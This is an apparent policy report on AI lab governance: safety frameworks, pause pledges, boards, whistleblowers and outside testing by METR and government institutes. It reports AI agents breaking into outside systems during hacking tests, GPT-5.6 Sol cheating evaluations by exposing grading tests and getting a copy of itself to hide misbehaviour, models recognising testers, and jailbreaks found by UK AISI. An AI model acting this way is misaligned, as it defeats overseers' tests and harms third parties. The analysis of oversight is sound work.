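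A broad exemption is easiest to justify when tests stay inside the laboratory. These tests harmed outside companies that had not agreed to take part. If the exemption covers such tests, European regulators could have authority over a model's public release but not over an earlier test in which it attacks someone.

### Who could have seen it coming

OpenAI's staff had enough information to stop the test by 27 June. By 5 July they also knew that the agents had taken over a company server, so they had good reason to find out why before restarting. The attack on another company was harder to predict, though the records included a 26 May incident in which agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's exposed credentials to create projects on Hugging Face.

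The lack of monitoring of these tests resembles the first type of governance failure, in which nobody looked for the risk. The events of June and July are closer to the second type, because people inside the company saw the warning signs. But there is no public evidence that senior managers heard a clear warning and overrode it. It seems more likely that the information never reached them in a form they understood.

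People outside OpenAI had almost no chance of noticing. Reporters could find the faults in Grok and Meta's chatbots by using them, but they had no access to an unreleased prototype. An outside evaluator who received the finished model shortly before launch would have been too late. Hugging Face could detect the attack only after it had begun.

An outsider with access to OpenAI's security alerts and staff could have seen the signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The outsider might not have acted differently, since OpenAI's own responders thought the test could continue and the outsider might have deferred to them. But an outsider would have been under less pressure to finish the test, and could have told the leaders handling the July outage about the message board. To prevent the break-in, the outsider would also have needed the authority to keep the tests switched off, or a quick way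 to reach someone who had it.

Anthropic's intrusions were harder to spot from outside. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. An auditor who read a random 1% of the test records would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six runs. Anthropic, though, found the first signs on the day it began its search and identified all three incidents by the next day, so it could have found the earliest one months sooner. An outsider could have discovered the underlying fault without the records, by checking whether the test machines could reach the internet.

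## Checks inside the company: written commitments, boards and dissenting staff

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a test. Written rules help a company avoid making hard decisions under pressure. A board can overrule the executives who apply the rules, and employees can object if the company ignores them. These internal checks are usually faster than outside ones, so the case for independent oversight depends on where the internal checks fail.

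### One threshold, step by step

A safety framework specifies a risk, a threshold, the tests the company will run, the safeguards it will need, who signs off and when exceptions apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a useful example because Anthropic told investors in November that it had reached one of the policy's thresholds.

The risk is that AI takes over AI research. If models speed up that research, other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. It will also consider it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

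Suppose that in a normal year Anthropic triples its computing and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further.

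No single test can measure the pace of progress, so staff have to infer it from several indicators. In August, Anthropic judged that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR read an unredacted version of the company's report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

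Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that said this model probably did not meet it. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the system card would not have learned that Anthropic considered the threshold met. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders also can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

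Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It also plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious conduct by staff or models. It wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than participants in its public reward programmes do. Separately, Anthropic recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet alone. These include a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

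Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then send the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses most of the directors. Anthropic needs the explicit approval of both only if its case relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the danger anyway. Requiring more approval in that situation makes sense because a company can use this argument to excuse almost anything.

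The threshold has two firmer consequences. Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report on such a model if the public version omits information readers need to judge the danger. It has also promised to delay development and deployment in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The promises to delay may rarely apply, because leads in capability have been short and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

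Anthropic also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date of the models METR assessed. Under the revision, steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The reasoning is sensible, because the company wants to detect runaway acceleration, but changing a threshold as the models approach it still invites suspicion.

### xAI's three versions

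xAI published three versions of its framework in just over ten months. The first was xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) followed in December, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. The table compares them with Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Step | Anthropic, July 2026 | xAI, August and December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
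|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | AI that speeds up AI research | Malicious use and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
| Threshold | Progress at double speed, or models that could replace the research staff | Model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on an honesty test | Risk must be "acceptable", with no published number |
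| Test | Several indicators of the pace of progress | Named public benchmarks and an internal set of questions | A long list of methods, with no named benchmarks |
| Safeguards | Security research, logging and behaviour tests | Refusal training, instructions and filters | Largely the same |
| Sign-off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Exception | Must delay only if clearly in the lead, or if all its competitors at this level have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched | In the December version, benefits may outweigh a risk that a benchmark identifies | None stated, but xAI judges what is acceptable |

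The honesty threshold was very weak, because a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. In the test, called MASK, a model is asked the same question neutrally and then under pressure to lie. In one case, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

A published numerical limit lets outsiders see when a company exceeds it. About a week after publishing the August framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% in its model card, which was over the framework's limit. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. That may be right, but the limit applied regardless of a model's purpose. Under the June 2026 version, xAI could release the same model after judging the risk acceptable, and nobody outside the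 company could show that it had broken its own rule.

The June version is better in other respects. It adds manipulation to the risks it covers and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also applies the test of acceptable risk to developing and using a model as well as releasing it, which matters after the intrusions of 2026. These changes follow the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, whose terms xAI cites, so the law seems to have made the document more thorough, though not more specific.

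None of the three versions lists sexual images of real people among its main risks, although the latest came out five months after Grok posted large numbers of them on X. In the version dated 30 December 2025, xAI wrote that it was monitoring public use of Grok on X and "rapidly responding" to risks. X had launched the image-editing feature the day before and did not restrict it for another nine days.

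### Promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

The change is clearest at Anthropic. In its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. In 2024 it reaffirmed its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and now says of its recommendations for the industry that "we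 cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Where it doesn't promise a delay, it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed increased competition and a lack of effective regulation for the change. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, because a rival can undercut a leader that alone promises to pause.

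GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives another argument for the change, that being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company won't keep. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the rewrite, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Mowshowitz criticizes the change and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises by making it.

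Anthropic admits that the situation it fears, in which it stops and less careful companies continue, "has not yet arisen". The company therefore gave up its promise before finding out what it would lose by keeping it. An exception that applied only if a competitor was about to overtake Anthropic with a less safe model would have kept more of the original commitment. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

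OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tied their commitments to what competitors do. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, barred it from releasing any model it still rated a high risk after adding safeguards. The 2025 version lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, though OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause work or take extra precautions. A year later it added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies did the same, because one company's precautions achieve little on their own.

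In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the highest risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. Axios does not give the new wording or Meta's reasons, so the evidence against Meta is weaker here.

Openly changing a voluntary policy is more honest than secretly ignoring it, and some revisions have strengthened the checks. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. But anyone who relied on the old promises, such as a legislator deciding whether a law was necessary, now has reason to discount the new ones.

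### Google's late model card

A promise to publish is easier to check than a promise to pause. Google had signed the same Seoul commitments as xAI, including the promise to be open about risk assessments. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card. The card appeared about three weeks later, and critics complained that it had few details about safety testing. Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

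In its defence, Google said that the model was an "experimental" release and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Early releases can help a company find faults that its own tests missed, but members of the public were already using this model and still needed to know how Google had tested it. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitment.

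This was a fairly mild case of late reporting, the fourth type of governance failure. Google had apparently done the testing, and nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone. The Seoul promise had no deadline, so Google could deny breaking it, as xAI could a few months later with Grok 4. If the promise had required publication on launch day, a breach would have been harder to deny.

### What a board can see and stop

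OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about AI safety.

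The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the dismissal last against the opposition of employees and investors the company needed. The crisis is weaker evidence about how a board would fare if it stopped a dangerous release, because the directors gave the public very little explanation for the dismissal. Employees might have sided with the board if it had presented an alarming test result.

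OpenAI has since changed its structure. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Meta's board has no comparable power under that company's safety framework.

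Using it is difficult because Altman, or someone he designates, still makes the initial decision, and the committee has to know about a problem in time to intervene. Even the leaders dealing with the July outage did not receive the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, so a committee of part-time directors would have had little chance of hearing about them. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To reduce this conflict, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial one as an observer without a vote.

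Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, splits control of its board between a trust and its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single special share, which lets them choose the other three directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they keep this control until the group that holds the share has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

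This arrangement does more to protect the company from shareholders who want faster profits than to protect the public from the founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October, its four members were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former central banker and a physicist.

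A vacancy can also deprive the trust of its board majority. One of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive could break a tie under the rules in force before the share sale.

OpenAI's committee has the clearer power to stop a release, which it can do with one decision. Anthropic's trust has the more secure power to replace directors, but this takes time and may happen after the launch. The trust's role in approving outside reviewers may be more useful in practice, because it gives people without shares in the company some influence over who examines its claims.

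### Employees who object

Employees often learn about a problem first. Anthropic tries to make use of this by sharing its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had promised to share them with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions. The company says growth and very sensitive information made the change necessary. Two hundred informed readers still make it much harder for the company to issue a misleading report, provided they can object safely.

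Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or mentioning the ban. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign.

Vox made the agreements public in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents containing such terms that he had signed. OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from their obligations. The agreements belong to the third type of governance failure, because the company had adopted a harmful practice as policy. They could also have hidden other failures, since the people best placed to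 describe those failures had a financial reason to keep quiet.

Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Its staff can report breaches of its policy anonymously and choose between recipients. xAI wrote in December 2025 that its employees could also report breaches anonymously and that it would protect them from retaliation.

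A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether such protection works. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

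The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals might discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

Either account could be right. A company that gives outside evaluators access still has to protect its secrets, and employees who work on safety still have to follow the rules. But a vague rule on sensitive information could give managers a pretext to remove a critic. The public cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI ran the investigation itself. An independent investigator could read the messages and publish a conclusion without revealing their contents.

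The dismissals could affect other employees even if OpenAI was right. They came 11 days after researchers' concerns had helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, and an employee with a similar concern now has to consider whether telling an evaluator could get them fired.

### What whistleblower laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some AI employees since January 2026. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the person who made the report and quarterly updates for directors. If the report accuses a director or senior officer, the company must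 not send that person the quarterly updates.

The Act omits a good deal:

- It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A contractor who labels training data, or a product manager who sees an alarming test, may not qualify.
- A catastrophic risk means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Meta's rules on flirting with children and the flattering version of GPT-4o would probably fall outside this definition.
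- The protected recipients do not include journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who took a concern to METR would therefore have to find protection elsewhere.

Other laws fill some of these gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but releasing a badly tested chatbot may not be illegal. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. They also protect contractors and former staff, and allow public disclosure in limited circumstances. But they may not protect someone who reports a dangerous internal test, because it is disputed whether the Act covers research.

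Some limits are reasonable, because if the law protected every disclosure to anyone, an employee could publish instructions for misusing a model and claim protection as a whistleblower. Also protecting disclosures to approved evaluators would be safer, since they already handle confidential material and can understand a technical complaint. Protection could be extended to contractors, and to reports of serious but non-catastrophic harms, without requiring anyone to publish secrets.

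### When leaders are the source of the failure

Insiders can act much faster than outsiders. OpenAI's staff withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and they now have only 30 minutes to respond to the company's most serious alerts. No regulator could even read the evidence in that time. Insiders also know how they trained a model and can search private records whenever they like. Anthropic searched such records and found intrusions that two of the affected organisations had missed.

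These advantages help most when the leadership wants to hear about the problem, and much less when the leadership has created it. A Meta employee who objected to the chatbot rules would have been questioning a document that the company's lawyers and chief ethicist had approved. If New Mexico's account is right, safety staff gave a warning and Mark Zuckerberg rejected parental controls anyway. Somebody had to be able to overrule him or tell the public, because more knowledge or faster internal reporting would not have changed his decision.

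A board can in principle do both, but it gets most of its information from the executives it supervises. Staff can report to the board directly, but they risk their careers by doing so. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring that at least one board member receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves every risk report.

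## Testing by outsiders before release

Outside evaluators can disagree with a developer's chief executive without risking a job at the company. They test many of the most capable models before release, and developers say they have fixed faults the evaluators found. But evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and often to publish their findings.

### From contract to publication

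OpenAI's arrangements are the easiest to follow because the company has published excerpts from its contracts. A typical test goes like this:

1. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement. In OpenAI's excerpts, this covers everything an unreleased model writes and any work the evaluator does with that model.
2. OpenAI gives the evaluator access to an early version of the model. If the test requires it, the company adds a version with fewer safeguards, the model's written reasoning or some of its own test results.
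3. The evaluator runs tests of its own design, for example on hacking, planning laboratory work or deceiving people.
4. The evaluator writes a report, which OpenAI must approve in writing before the evaluator can publish it.
5. OpenAI summarises the results in the system card, and the evaluator may publish a longer version.

One set of OpenAI's terms lets researchers publish, without asking permission, results from a version that is already public, and most information stops being confidential after two years. OpenAI's control is therefore tightest just before launch, when a warning would be most useful.

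Outsiders sometimes review a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI trained deliberately dangerous versions to see how useful a criminal could make it. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat this, so the company spent several weeks showing reviewers its methods and results. It changed the procedure on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. A written reply like this would be useful after every outside test and would take the developer very little work.

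### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw chain of thought. The company also answered questions about its safety claims and provided a guide to running the model in its coding software.

METR set out to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it hid code in its draft submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

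| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

None of these methods works well here. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit in that row is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

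METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but because it rests partly on OpenAI's own figures, it is a weaker check on the company than a successful measurement would have been.

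METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because a company that notices cheating would probably notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Evaluators may struggle to tell a secretive model from a well-behaved one, since both could produce the same test results.

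The following month, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in, which showed that METR had identified a tendency that mattered. The break-in also weakened METR's favorable assessment of OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use, because that monitoring didn't cover the hacking tests. METR could judge the monitoring only by the incidents OpenAI chose to share.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. Formally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

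METR defends the arrangement as a good way to develop outside testing without the friction of formal oversight. It also thinks developers are entitled to check reports for trade secrets. To its credit, OpenAI allowed an unflattering report to be published. But METR had concluded that the model was below the critical threshold, so nobody yet knows what OpenAI would do if a report found a model too dangerous to release.

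### What government institutes test

CAISSI (called CAISI until recently), the US government's testing centre within the Commerce Department, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

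CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards or none. Its agreements also allow testing in classified settings, an important advantage over private evaluators, who usually can't compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons.

The UK AI Security Institute tests for similar dangers, as well as for abilities that could help a model evade human control. It also attacks models' safeguards to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. It has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, though some safeguards have become much stronger. Jailbreaking one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking the other.

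Developers can decline to take part in either country's tests. They can also ignore the results, and their freedom to do so became controversial in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. UK AISI had rated the model the most capable in the world on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from misusing it, but the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

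OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed the final safeguards blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks they knew of. But UK AISI could not test the final version properly. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that neither OpenAI nor any other developer should make that decision.

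Hashim acknowledged that the new safeguards might work and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring accounts and banning suspicious users. UK AISI's test was useful because it led OpenAI to repair a serious weakness, but the institute could not confirm that the repair worked. The original attack took six hours, so letting the same experts try again would probably have delayed the launch by a few days at most.

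The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 "within hours", and that OpenAI said it had dealt with them before the public release.

### How voluntary is American testing?

In his order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), President Trump objects to "overly burdensome regulation", rules out compulsory licensing of AI models, and asks officials to design a voluntary system instead. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the system covers, and developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days. Officials finished the system by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not tell Semafor whether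 it would publish the details.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government banned people who weren't US citizens from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic built a better system for blocking jailbreaks.

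According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Amazon reportedly prompted the ban by discovering a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. If Anthropic is right, the government treated Fable 5 more harshly than its competitors. Anthropic asked for a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and for officials to apply it consistently.

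At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6, on 26 June, to a small group of partners. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the company released the model to the public on 9 July. OpenAI said it did not want such government control over access to become the "long-term default".

A White House official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That was the legal position, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI had also just seen a competitor lose its newest product for more than two weeks, so it could hardly treat the government's request as optional.

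These episodes show that a government can delay a release when it wants to. But the government published no standard that a model had to meet, so the episodes can't show whether it delayed the right releases. Without a published standard, developers can't prepare to meet it, and the public can't tell whether officials applied one evenly or responded to whichever problem they heard about first.

### CAISSI and the White House

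In November, the Associated Press said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials who would not give their names. A month earlier, Reuters had relayed a similar account from The Information, in which three senior CAISSI officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

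The centre was already weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, named Cairncross among the officials who told it to stop. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios in June asking that the centre resume publishing, as his office announced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

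Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. Both could happen. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI result, but outsiders would struggle to find out while the centre publishes nothing.

### How independent are these tests?

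The table applies the five features of independence to the three evaluators.

| Feature | METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | Weak. OpenAI decides whom to admit and offers payment, which some evaluators decline | Fairly strong. The state pays, but developers must agree to take part | Fairly strong, for the same reasons |
| What the evaluator may see | Fairly strong. Unrestricted model, raw reasoning and some internal information | Mixed. Early access, but no proper test of GPT-5.5's final safeguards | Fairly strong. Often a model without safeguards |
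| Who sets the scope | Strong. METR chose its tests | Strong | Strong against developers, though limited to national security |
| Who controls publication | Weak on paper, better in practice | Fairly strong in practice. Its criticisms of GPT-5.5 became public | Weak. Officials stopped publication |
| Whether it can stop a release | No | No | No, though the government above it has restricted releases |

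Public money makes an evaluator less dependent on the developer but can make it more dependent on politicians. A government that wants its own companies to win also has reason to keep quiet about their faults. UK AISI does best overall, although it has no power over a release. All three need the developer's cooperation. Unless a law requires outside evaluation, a company can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

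### What capability tests leave out

Most of these tests measure whether a model could help somebody cause a catastrophe. That is a sensible priority when there are few specialists to do the testing. The results are also fairly clear for weaker models, because a model that can't design a weapon won't do so whatever its intentions. METR concentrated on capability for a similar reason, though it expects intentions to matter more as models improve.

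But these tests would not have examined the Grok feature that undressed people in photographs. xAI signed its agreement with CAISI four months after that feature launched, and signing earlier would have made little difference because the centre tests for threats to national security. Strong and weak models can both edit photographs, so a capability score would not have revealed the danger.

Outside testers were even less able to examine Meta's chatbot rules, because these were in an internal document. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, raised no concerns about weapons or hacking either. OpenAI now gets useful advice from doctors and a council on well-being, but advisers who never test a particular update can't tell the company whether it is safe.

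Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. Once everyone agrees that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, measuring the ability again adds little. The important questions are then whether the safeguards hold and how the model behaves when nobody is checking.

### Models that recognise their testers

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers during a rather clumsy test of political flattery, "I’d prefer if we were just honest about what’s happening". Anthropic accepts that a model may act differently when it recognises an evaluation. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment.

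In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published a study of a related problem, whether models change their behaviour according to who is using them. This can easily happen in practice, because some coding tools show the model the user's email address. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities, in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
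- people with invented names at the same organisations
- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the American public

Each identity had an email address and a short note giving the person's name and background. The model did four kinds of task, with about 100 questions in each, where the user's identity should have made no difference. It chose what to do in ethical dilemmas and stated how confident it was that it would act that way. It also estimated its chance of solving difficult exam questions, graded other answers out of 10, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful. The researchers compared the results for each identity with the average for the American public.

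Claude's confidence in its own choices fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points with well-known people in AI, and its estimated chance of solving a hard problem fell by 1.5 points. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower and was 4 percentage points more likely to reason before stating its confidence. These differences were too consistent to be chance, but they are too small to make any developer reconsider a launch.

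Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for the public. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to be suspicious. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effect. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment, and they think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training.

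The researchers then tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. The identity with the strongest effect differed between models, however. For GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, it was that of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Askell's ranked 45th.

The study is good evidence that models treat some people differently, but weak evidence that existing safety tests are wrong. It mostly measured models' descriptions of themselves and their judgments of borderline cases, not whether they could carry out an attack. The model did not refuse requests from well-known people in AI noticeably less often than requests from other users. In early trials, the researchers found no clear effect on some more objective tasks, such as deciding whether another model had cheated.

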